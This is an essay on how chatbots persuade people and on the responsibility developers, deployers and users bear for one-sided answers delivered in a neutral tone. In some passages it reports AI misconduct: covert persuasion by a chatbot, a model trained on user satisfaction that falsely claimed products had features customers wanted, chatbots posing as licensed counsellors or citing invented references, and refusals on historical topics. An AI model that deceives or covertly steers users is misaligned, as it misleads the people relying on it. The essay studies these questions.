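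Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimated that hidden persuasion would have moved a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and that the open conversation would have moved it by 21 points.

Much of the gap exists because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group's users never saw a mention. That share would have been higher if the researchers hadn't added an economics story and some suggested topics to every user's home page after five weeks. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it.

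The rarity of the hidden arguments only partly explains their small effect. Even among people who received them because of their group, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in an open one, and a passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The effect may also fade with time. It looked larger among people who had a conversation where the subject could come up within a day of the final survey, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

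Laboratory studies may also overstate the effect because people trust researchers. PsyPost, reporting on a related experiment, notes that taking part in a scientific study could make an AI seem more neutral than elsewhere. But the field experiment partly shared this weakness, because its participants knew they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material.

An AI can also be persuasive without seeming neutral. Participants rated the open conversation as far more biased than an unrelated chat (by 1.28 standard deviations), yet it had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign. The open conversation contained much more argument, so this isn't a fair test of neutrality, but it suggests that the amount of argument matters more than how impartial the chatbot seems.

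Users also partly noticed the hidden persuasion. They were slightly more likely than people who had the unmodified chatbot to say that the chatbot felt biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that pushed users harder could lose customers.

Unlike users in the main experiment, the shop worker raised the topic. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues fits this case better. During the first four weeks, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced account. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, about five times the effect of the hidden campaign. Three weeks later, an effect of 0.101 remained.

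### Small effects across many users

If the 1-point estimate were right, hidden persuasion would change the votes of about 10,000 of every million users. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects this small could matter in a close election. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true number could be several times larger or zero.

Small effects on individuals add up most when they all push in the same direction. In the field experiment, the chatbot argued against whatever each user already believed, so the shifts would partly cancel out across the population. A chatbot that gave every worker the employers' case would push them all the same way, though campaigns, friends and news outlets would still push some of them back. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that this kind of competing influence makes AI less likely to disrupt public debate.

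Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior author of the study of history summaries, says its modest effects "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. In the field experiment, Velez and colleagues surveyed people seven times over eight weeks and found no clear evidence that the effect grew. But most users saw only a few mentions of basic income, so heavier exposure remains largely untested.

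A reputation for neutrality may also increase AI's influence by leading people to consult it more often. In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, 284 people could choose whom to consult while checking political facts. They preferred AI to partisans on the other side and, to a lesser extent, to partisans on their own side, although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. The researchers attribute this to AI's perceived neutrality. Experiments that assign everyone a chatbot can't detect this effect, because participants don't choose whom to ask.

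## What kind of harm does a falsely neutral answer do?

An answer that changes someone's mind doesn't necessarily harm them, since it may bring them closer to the truth. The reply about job losses does seem harmful, even though each of its sentences is true, but writers on AI disagree about what the harm is and who suffers it. This disagreement matters for responsibility because a misled worker could complain to the employment office, whereas slow damage to what a whole society knows may leave no particular person with a complaint.

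### Harm to the person who asks

On the simplest view, the harm is that the worker comes to believe, falsely, that economists agree that minimum-wage increases reduce retail employment. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knew that the research was divided could read the same reply and come to no harm.

A person can also trust a correct answer too much. Suppose better research eventually shows that increases do eliminate retail jobs. The worker correctly expected losses, but was surer than the evidence allowed at the time. Someone that sure has little reason to look for other evidence, and may trust the chatbot more on the next question because it was right about this one.

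In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) blame such misplaced trust partly on models that sound equally confident about everything. This criticism applies to some current models more than others, because they differ widely in how much they hedge.

The same three researchers worry that people will rely on language models instead of thinking critically themselves. Relying on others is not harmful in itself, and hardly anyone could check a payroll study alone. The worry is more convincing for questions of value, such as whether higher pay for most workers is worth some lost jobs, because an impersonal answer can make a value judgment look like a research finding. The reply to the worker does little of this harm because the worker asked about facts. A carefully balanced answer could do more harm if it ended by saying whether to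 support the increase and the worker simply adopted that view.

### Where early lists of harms put it

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were classifying the harms of language models before ChatGPT existed. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
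- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious use
- harms from conversation with a human-like system
- harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs

The effects of a neutral tone fall under several of the 21 risks, though neutral tone is not itself one of them. The misinformation area includes misleading information, less well-informed users and the loss of trust in shared information. The first area includes answers that present one group's norms as universal, for example by assuming that every family has a mother, a father and children.

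The conversation area is a less obvious fit. Weidinger and colleagues feared that people would rely too much on a system because it seemed human. A neutral tone could also lead to overreliance, but by making the system seem free of human opinions and interests.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) lists four parties that a text can harm: the people it is about, its readers, its apparent author and society. The apparent author is whoever the text seems to come from, such as a person whose email an AI has completed. The worker is a reader, and society is affected if many people get similar replies. A neutral tone leaves no obvious author to harm, but "Studies show" credits researchers in general with a conclusion that some of them reject.

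Rauh and colleagues also separated harm done by a single output from harm that appears only across many. A slur is harmful by itself. A model that nearly always makes doctors male may be spreading a stereotype, even though a single sentence such as "He was a doctor" is harmless. The reply to the worker could be harmful in both ways. An economist could see from this reply alone that half the research is missing, but only a comparison of many answers would show whether the model tends to favour employers.

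Tests at that time were poorly suited to finding this problem. Of the 17 that Rauh and colleagues reviewed, only four assessed harm in single outputs, and all but three treated the people written about as the ones harmed. A test could count how often a model endorsed conspiracy theories, but it could not show whether this weakened democracy.

Later work paid more attention to where people use a model. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a hazard from the harm it can cause and from the risk, which combines the harm's likelihood and severity. A swimming pool is a hazard, a drowning is a harm, and the risk is greater if the people nearby can't swim. On this view, a slanted answer in a neutral tone is a hazard. The minimum-wage reply would carry little risk as dialogue in a novel, but much more on a public employment office's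 website, where people look for facts to act on. The deployer therefore affects the risk by choosing the setting, even if the answer stays the same.

### Unfairness to people whose views are missing

An answer can also wrong people who never read it. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker used the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the shared concepts people need to make sense of their experience or explain it to others.

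*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates testimonial injustice with the residents of Flint, Michigan, who complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

Kay and colleagues extend the idea of testimonial injustice to AI. Between people, it requires only that a listener gives the speaker too little credit. When an algorithm is involved, they argue, people must also give the machine too much credit, so that they believe it over the people it discredits. Neutral tone matters here because people are more likely to give that extra credit to a system that seems objective.

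One of their examples comes from a January 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. ChatGPT wrote Chinese government propaganda that denied the internment of Uyghurs and referred to "vocational education and training centers". The phrase could have come from an administrative report, but extensive evidence and eyewitness accounts describe mass detention and forced labour. The tester had asked for propaganda, so the example doesn't show what an ordinary question would have produced.

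In 2023 two researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For one strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower numbers on average when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. A reader who used only one of these languages would have had no sign that the number depended on the language.

Such patterns are more serious because so many people use AI. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that billions of AI interactions a day can imply that some languages and ways of knowing don't matter.

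It is less clear whether anyone has to be at fault. According to *Equity Bias* (2026), AI systems themselves commit both kinds of injustice. But Fricker's testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and a model probably can't be prejudiced in the way an official in Flint could be. If it can't, either the prejudice belongs to the people who wrote or selected the training text, or "testimonial injustice" has to include unfair results that nobody's prejudice caused.

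The minimum-wage reply is a borderline case. It presents employers' reports as "studies" and leaves out what low-paid workers say about their own jobs. If that happened because employers can afford to publish more, the result may be unfair to those workers, but it doesn't obviously come from prejudice against them. The reply also leaves out research by David Card and Alan Krueger, who were Princeton professors, not members of a marginalised group.

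Some views are marginal for good reason, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. So people can't tell whether an answer is unjust to a group only from how much space it gives them. They also have to judge the group's evidence, and that judgment may itself be prejudiced.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues use the term "careless speech" for AI text that lacks appropriate care for truth. Their definition has two parts. The text must answer a prompt that calls for facts, in a form that an average user would reasonably take as truthful. It must also have at least one of seven flaws:

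- false or invented facts
- sources from only one viewpoint or school of thought
- missing context, even if everything stated is correct
- no sign of uncertainty
- no references
- references that aren't based on the text they cite
- inaccurate summaries of the works it refers to

The reply to the worker contains no false sentences, but it has four of these flaws: it relies on one side, leaves out the other research, expresses no uncertainty and cites no sources. This account fits the case better than the others discussed here because it treats a trustworthy appearance as part of the problem.

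Wachter and colleagues write that only humans can care or fail to care, and that careless speech results from developers' decisions. But they also think that models built to predict text will inevitably produce some of it. If so, anyone who accused a developer of carelessness over a one-sided answer would also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, such as testing answers on well-known disputes.

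The immediate harm is that a reader is misinformed. Wachter and colleagues are more concerned about a slower, collective harm. They expect majority accounts to reach more people and minority accounts to reach fewer, because models tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training text. As people publish the answers online and developers train the next models on them, those models repeat the pattern more strongly. Safety rules can add to the harm if they make models refuse to discuss subjects such as historical violence against ethnic groups.

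Wachter and colleagues' best illustration is the Scots edition of Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. Few people noticed the errors because the pages had few readers. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote English with an accent. They use the exchange to show how errors in a trusted source can reach a model, although one exchange can't establish where the model learned them.

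The wider prediction is plausible but largely untested. Much of the evidence that models get worse when trained on AI output came from image systems, and Wachter and colleagues inferred that text systems would behave similarly. They also wrote that nobody could yet fully describe the collective harms.

If everyone learns from the same model that smoking causes cancer, shared knowledge improves. The danger is that everyone can also learn the same mistake. Badly informed columnists will be wrong in different ways and can correct one another, but workers who have all read the employers' case will find that their colleagues agree with them. In one experiment, essays written with heavy chatbot help more often took no side. This suggests that opinions can become more alike in this way, but the experiment was small.

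### A duty to be truthful

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to companies that provide general-purpose models and to commercial products built on them. These companies would have to bring their models closer to "ground truth", meaning reliable evidence, and make it a design goal to draw on varied and representative sources. They could, for example, show how uncertain an answer is or train models further on reliable sources. Existing European law imposes only limited duties of this kind in particular sectors.

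In the worker's case, the duty would fall on the technology company. It would fall less clearly on the employment office, which isn't selling a commercial product. The duty would cover an answer that is true but one-sided, unlike a ban on false statements.

The two main requirements can conflict, because drawing on many viewpoints could produce false balance on a question such as climate change. Wachter and colleagues want companies to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. This would at least stop companies from settling such conflicts in private, but a majority can be wrong about the evidence. Wachter and colleagues also accept that reasonable people will disagree about whether a given answer is careless speech, so a court might struggle to enforce the duty except in clear cases.

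### Are chatbots bullshitting?

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Bullshit therefore need not be false, as Frankfurt explains in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*. He thought bullshitters' indifference to the truth made bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying.

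Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this to chatbots in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that a language model predicts what text should come next, and that nothing in that process checks whether the text is true. They conclude that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right.

"ChatGPT is Bullshit" objects to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations". When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which usually shows him the world accurately, has failed. A chatbot that invents a court case is working as it always does. The paper also warns that treating the program as an agent can shift blame away from its programmers and users. "The AI hallucinated" sounds like an accident, while "the company released a system that doesn't check its claims" describes a decision someone made.

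The word "bullshit" is open to a similar objection, which the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) develops. A bullshitter is normally a person who is indifferent to the truth. Indifference seems to be a state of mind, and saying something seems to require an intention to communicate. Wind that whistles "shhh" through the trees, for example, isn't telling anyone to be quiet. If models have no minds, calling them bullshitters may be a mistake about what kind of thing they are.

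Sarah Fisher suggests a definition of bullshit that doesn't require a mind. By her definition, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. Models don't have to do this, because developers can add safeguards. In 2023 ChatGPT responded to one of her prompts with an invented story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. A month later it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Wachter and colleagues object to describing models as wholly unconcerned with truth, because developers train them to be truthful among other aims.

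Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to truth without settling whether models have minds. Their "Bullshit Index" compares the probability a model assigns to a statement being true, in a multiple-choice test, with whether it asserts that statement to a user. The formula is BI = 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two. An honest speaker would have an r near 1 and a consistent liar an r near −1, so both would score near 0. A speaker whose claims were uncorrelated with its beliefs would score near 1.

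In the simulated shop, training on immediate user satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. When a model had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it described the product as having it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% of the time after. Its multiple-choice answers changed much less, which suggests that it hadn't become more confused about the facts. So, at least in those older models, indifference to truth can depend on what a developer rewards.

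The index would probably not detect the problem with the worker's reply, because a model could rate all three sentences as true, assert them, and score near 0. The reply would also pass Sarah Fisher's test if the system had checked each sentence before sending it. "Bullshit" is a good description of a system that doesn't check its claims, but a reply can leave out half the evidence even if the system checked every claim in it.

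### Where the accounts disagree

On each of these accounts, an answer can do harm without containing a false sentence. The accounts differ on who is harmed, whether anyone is to blame, and what would rebut the complaint about the worker's reply.

| Account | Who is harmed | Must someone be at fault? | The complaint fails if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The worker | No | The worker already knows that the research is divided |
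| Misplaced trust | The worker | No | The worker's confidence matches the evidence |
| Loss of judgment | The worker | No | The worker still weighs the question |
| Epistemic injustice | Low-paid workers as a group | Yes for Fricker, no on looser views | Their view got little space because its evidence was weak |
| Damage to shared knowledge | Society | No | Few people get such replies, or other sources correct them |
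| Careless speech | The worker and society | Yes, the developer | The reply shows its sources, both sides and the uncertainty |
| Bullshit | The worker and respect for truth | No, if indifference can be mindless | The system assessed each claim for truth |

If the technology company adds a step that checks every sentence and the reply passes, the complaint about bullshit is much weaker, but the worker is just as misled. If the office instead withdraws the chatbot after a single conversation, society has lost almost nothing, but the worker is no better off.

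The accounts also suggest different remedies. A note saying that economists disagree could correct the worker's belief, but it wouldn't get low-paid workers' views heard or stop the next model from learning from the same reports.

### Encyclopedias and newspapers

A sceptic can reasonably ask what is new about this harm. Encyclopedias have used an impersonal voice for centuries, sometimes to state prejudices as facts. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 described Black people as mentally inferior to white people in much the same tone it used to describe rivers. *The Economist* prints most of its articles without bylines. The worker would have formed the same false belief if the three sentences about job losses had been in a reference book.

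The sceptic is right about what happens in the reader's mind. A chatbot's error differs most clearly in how other people find and correct it. The 1911 *Britannica* printed the same words for everyone, so critics could quote them and later editors could replace them. In 2020 a Reddit user discovered who had written so much of the Scots Wikipedia, because Wikipedia publishes every page's editing history. A chatbot's answer has no such history. Usually only one person sees it, and the next worker who asks may get different wording, so a union that wanted to object might never see the answer.

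Readers also know more about a newspaper's leanings. Regular readers of *The Economist* know that it favours free markets and can allow for that, but the worker has no reason to connect the chatbot's reply with a retailers' association.

Other supposed differences between chatbots and other sources are weaker. AI isn't alone in giving many people the same account of a subject, since Wikipedia does so for millions and news agencies supply identical reports to many papers. Chatbots have an advantage over print, because a reader can ask for the other side and get it within seconds, but the reader would need to suspect that there was another side. A chatbot that uses retrieval and links to its sources is closer to an encyclopedia in this respect, provided the links include the sources that shaped the answer.

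## Who is morally responsible for what a chatbot says?

The obvious person to blame for a misleading claim is whoever made it, which is hard to determine when a chatbot says "Studies show that minimum-wage increases cost jobs in retail". The neutral wording doesn't identify a speaker, and the software that produced the sentence may be unable to claim anything. If the shop worker later learns about the research the answer left out, they could blame the chatbot, the employment office, the technology company or nobody.

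### Who is making the claim?

Philosophers use "assertion" to mean putting a sentence forward as true. Someone who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone has said the sentence without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) sets out the arguments for and against the idea that chatbots make assertions.

There is a reasonable case that chatbots make claims. Developers train them to give accurate information, and people use them because they often do. People object to false sentences in a chatbot's answer but not in a story it writes, which suggests they take the answer as a claim. Chatbots can also defend an answer, explain it, or withdraw it when a user points out a mistake, much as people do with their own claims.

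On the other side, assertion seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker intends the listener to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. A chatbot probably doesn't have such elaborate intentions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, adds a moral requirement that people who share knowledge by asserting things care about getting them right for the listener. Almotahari thinks today's chatbots can't care in this way and therefore can't assert anything.

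The objection that matters most for blame comes from Butlin and Viebahn (2025), who argue that only something open to sanction can make an assertion. A person who often makes false claims loses credibility, which is bad for them. Users can also lose trust in a chatbot, and training can make the model respond to their ratings, but the loss of trust isn't bad for the chatbot if it has no interests of its own. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. Enough reports make the thermometer recalibrate itself, but this doesn't punish it.

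### What each answer means for blame

If chatbots do make assertions, the worker could say that the chatbot made a misleading claim. It wouldn't follow that the chatbot deserves blame, since a young child can make a claim without being fully responsible for it. The chatbot also couldn't do much in response to blame. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can't apologise, partly because they lack the self-awareness that a genuine "I" requires. A model can print "I'm sorry, I should have mentioned the other studies" without anyone having accepted fault. A company could also use the view that chatbots make assertions as an excuse, by saying that the claim was the chatbot's and not its own.

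A second possibility is that the chatbot speaks for someone else. In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter says the words, but her father is making the request and is responsible for it. On this view, a chatbot's claim on the employment office's website is the office's claim, and the office is as responsible for it as if a member of staff had written it.

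Williams and Bayne object that there is usually nobody in the father's position, because no person chose or approved the chatbot's words. This objection is strong for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, but weaker for an organisation that endorses a system's output in advance, such as a police department that lets an AI system issue traffic fines. The office falls somewhere in between, because it invited the public to consult the chatbot on an official site but may have seen itself as offering a tool rather than vouching for every answer.

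A third possibility is that nobody asserts anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that users are engaged in a kind of make-believe, like children treating a cardboard box as a fire engine. But users can still form false beliefs. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences can be true or false even if no speaker means anything by them. The worker's complaint would then resemble a driver's complaint about a fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty. The gauge hasn't lied, but the people who built it, installed it or failed to check it may be responsible. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly concludes that either the user or the company must be legally liable for harm done by a chatbot's words.

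Williams and Bayne prefer a middle position. They think chatbots are "proto-asserters", speakers that partly have some of the abilities assertion requires. A toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked about their day is also a proto-asserter, though with a different mix of abilities. Williams and Bayne say little about blame, but their comparison suggests an approach to it. Adults correct toddlers without seriously blaming them, and expect parents to supervise. If a chatbot is a proto-asserter, the people who built it and released it to the public have a duty to supervise it, especially where strangers will act on what they read.

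None of these views makes the chatbot a good candidate for full blame, so the debate about assertion affects responsibility less than it might seem. It matters more for whom the worker can ask to justify the claim. When a colleague says that studies show job losses, the worker is entitled to ask "Which studies?" and the colleague ought to have an answer. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as spokespeople doesn't tell us who owes that answer when a chatbot makes the claim, and that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a broader idea of responsibility.

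A more practical solution may be for the office to promise that a named member of staff will defend or correct any answer a worker challenges. That promise would oblige the office to give the worker a justification, whatever philosophers decide about assertion.

### When nobody seems responsible

People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that this is wrong if the machine learns, because neither of them can predict its behaviour, even in principle. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies this argument to chatbots. Engineers can describe a model's general tendencies, but they can't easily explain why it produced a particular word.

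The best reply is that people can be responsible for a kind of harm without having predicted the particular instance. The owner of a dog that bites can be responsible for the next bite without knowing who the victim will be. Similarly, the technology company could have predicted that its model would sometimes give only one side of a well-known dispute, even if nobody there could have predicted the three sentences about the minimum wage. Developers publish tests for this fault. The responsibility gap may be real when a system fails in a way nobody had reason to expect, but it shrinks as evidence about a type of failure builds up. Even when nobody deserves blame, the company may owe users an explanation and a correction.

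Responsibility can also seem to disappear when many people share it. This is called the problem of many hands, and in the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. The causes included software errors, missing safety hardware, unhelpful error messages and poor testing, so no single person had caused the accidents.

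The reply to the worker also had many causes. In the course of their ordinary work, engineers filtered the training text, raters preferred confident answers, and an official asked for short ones. *Irresponsible Counselors* calls the likely result "mutual deflection", in which everyone cites the system's complexity to reduce their own share of responsibility.

A person isn't less responsible for a harm just because others are responsible too. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, each is fully to blame. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) makes this point about AI. It divides responsibility among developers, institutions and users, but denies that this makes any of them less responsible.

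This reply works well for the lifeguards because both had a duty to act, but less well when nobody was assigned to check for one-sided answers. In that case, the blame should fall mainly on the managers who could have assigned someone. Nissenbaum's recommendations included clearer standards of care for people who build software, which would settle in advance what each of them has to check.

### When the nearest person gets the blame

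The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem, in which one person gets too much of the blame. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure. The operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases was the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

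The user is usually the person closest to a chatbot's answer, so the technology company and the office could both say the worker should have checked it. Within the office, a junior official who typed the system prompt might be blamed for a decision senior managers made.

Sometimes, though, the nearest person is at fault. Suppose the official had tested the chatbot, seen that it gave only the employers' case, and launched it anyway without telling anyone. The official shouldn't be excused just because a complicated system was involved. Elish's idea is a useful reason to compare the blame people receive with the control they had, but being close to a failure doesn't make someone guilty or innocent.

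### Four grounds for responsibility

A fair division needs some basis other than who is nearest or who is easiest to find. Four grounds seem relevant:

- **Causal contribution:** how much someone's actions helped to produce the misleading answer or the user's trust in it.
- **Foresight:** whether they knew, or should have known, that this kind of answer was likely.
- **Power to prevent:** whether they could have avoided the harm at a reasonable cost.
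- **Benefit:** what they gain from the system.

Benefit works differently from the others. Making money from a chatbot doesn't make a company guilty of a failure it couldn't have foreseen, but it is a good reason for the company to pay for testing and for putting mistakes right. Otherwise, other people bear the losses from a product the company profits from.

| Ground | Technology company | Employment office | Shop worker |
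|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Chose the training text and shaped the model's tone | Put the chatbot on an official site and wrote its instructions | Asked a reasonable question |
| Foresight | Can test many disputed questions and knows that models can be one-sided | Knows workers will ask about wages but may not know the research | Sees one answer with no hint of another side |
| Power to prevent | Can retrain the model but can't check every customer's service | Can test likely questions, add sources or withdraw the chatbot | Can ask for the other side but has no reason to |
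| Benefit | Is paid for the model | Saves staff time | Gets quick, free information |

On these facts, the technology company seems most responsible for the slant. The office seems responsible for much of the worker's trust in the answer, since the same three sentences would have carried less authority on an unknown website. The worker bears very little responsibility. The trade association whose reports shaped the answer may bear some too, though its position differs because it never offered anyone a chatbot.

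How responsibility is divided between the company and the office would depend on what each told the other. If the company had warned its customers that the model was unreliable on economic policy, the office would bear more of the responsibility. If the company had advertised the model as objective, the office would have had a better reason to rely on it.

### If the office asks for impartiality

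If the office's system prompt had included the words "Answer impartially," it would be harder to accuse the office of indifference, because the instruction would show that the office cared about fairness. But the office could no longer say that the possibility of slant had never occurred to it.

The instruction was enough only if the office had good reason to think it would work. Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness made Claude Opus 4.7 only somewhat more consistent, so instructions can help but don't remove the problem. The office could have tested its own instruction by asking the chatbot ten obvious questions about wages and benefits and showing the answers to an economist. If it skipped this check, it is still partly to blame.

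The instruction could even make things worse. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, readers trusted answers more when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. If the instruction makes the reply sound more careful without adding the missing research, the worker has even less reason to doubt it.

Some of the responsibility would move to the technology company, particularly if it had told customers that the model reliably follows such instructions. But the office's share would grow if it also advertised "impartial answers" on its website, because it would then have made a claim in its own name, which could be attributed to it without a theory of chatbot assertion.

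### If the worker ignores a warning

Many chatbots carry a notice such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." Ignoring this notice would add little to the worker's responsibility, because it doesn't indicate which answers to doubt or what might be wrong with them. Checking might not have helped either, because every sentence in the reply was true. A worker who looked up the first one would have found real studies showing job losses.

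The office also couldn't assume that a general notice would protect people. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general warning about AI bias had no detectable effect on how much a chatbot persuaded people.

A specific warning can shift more of the responsibility to the user. Suppose the reply had ended with "This answer mainly gives the employers' case. Economists disagree, and you can read both sides here." The worker would then know the answer was one-sided and could read the other side in a few minutes. If they ignored the warning and told a union meeting that the research was settled, they would bear a good share of the responsibility for misleading their colleagues.

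The office would still bear some of the responsibility, though, because it would have published the answer knowing it was slanted. Warning users is useful, but the office should also correct the slant.

### Where people put the blame

People's judgements can show whether the problems that Matthias, Nissenbaum and Elish described happen in practice, though they can't settle who deserves blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in a preregistered experiment. Each person judged two of four invented cases (398 judgements in total): a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.

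About 36% of participants blamed the AI system at least partly in at least one case. Participants blamed it more often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. They gave it some blame in about 40% of judgements on the leaked manuscript but only 10% of those on the weight-loss plan. People who thought everyday AI systems had more ability to plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

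The researchers then told participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had started with the same division in the manuscript case made very different changes:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
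| Participant B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI system's fault to the deployer. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C reduced the deployer's share and gave more to the victim and the user.

Nguyen and colleagues measured these changes in two ways. The first assumes that the deployer should take on all of the AI system's fault, so any increase in the victim's or user's share counts as shifted blame, as with participants B and C. By this measure, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI. The second accepts a proportional increase in everyone's share and counts only larger increases, such as participant C's, which lowers the figure to 27%.

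The higher figure depends on the view that an AI system's fault really belongs to the deployer. One participant held that view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." For someone who doesn't share it, the 27% is better evidence that people blame whoever is left. But some of those changes may have been random. Nguyen and colleagues ignored very small changes but had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new in between.

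In these cases the victim and the user were different people, but the shop worker is both. If people judged the worker's case the same way, any blame shifted to the victim or the user would fall on the worker.

In the experiment's weight-loss case, the victim had ignored the AI system's recommendation to see a doctor. Once participants could no longer blame the AI system, they gave this victim 64% of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the case to suggest about 50%. In the data-loss case, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups and got 41%. The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much the ignored warnings affected these ratings.

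Participants also said whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to prevent it. These conditions predicted which party got more blame better than they predicted how much it got. In 84% of comparisons, a party that met more of the conditions got at least as much fault as one that met fewer. But two parties that met the same conditions got shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. This is a reason to use conditions like these to rank the parties, but to distrust exact percentages.

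The experiment treated the technology company that developed the chatbot and the office that deployed it as one party, so it can't show how people would divide blame between them.

### Blaming the company, the model or the user

People's answers also depend on what went wrong. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven kinds of manipulative chatbot behaviour. When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor ("simulated authority"), 22 people held the company responsible, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When a chatbot supported its answer with academic references that looked invented, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user.

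The difference may arise because a fake licence looks like something a company designed or allowed, while a fake reference looks more like a malfunction. People might also see a one-sided answer in a neutral tone as a malfunction, if they notice the slant at all. After seeing a politically slanted answer about an election, one interview participant pointed out that users can hardly avoid a slant they haven't noticed. Another thought that a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", which suggests that a disclaimer can make a company seem less responsible even if it does little to protect users.

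In a larger study, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 815 Americans ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) for various harms. On average, they ranked the user as most responsible (about 1.8), followed by the developer or deployer (about 2.0) and the AI system (about 2.2).

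These averages are close together, and the choice of scenarios probably explains much of their order. In several scenarios the user passed on an AI system's mistake to other people, and in one the user deliberately ran a misinformation campaign, but the shop worker did neither. In the scenario closest to the worker's, a restaurant chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours, but "the user" there could mean either the restaurant or the customer.

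Hou and colleagues also tested whether the way people write about AI affects whom readers blame. Participants ranked who was to blame before and after reading articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, or as a tool that people use. The wording made little or no difference to the rankings. This is some evidence against the worry that calling AI an agent shifts blame away from companies, although a single reading session can't show how years of such language might affect readers.

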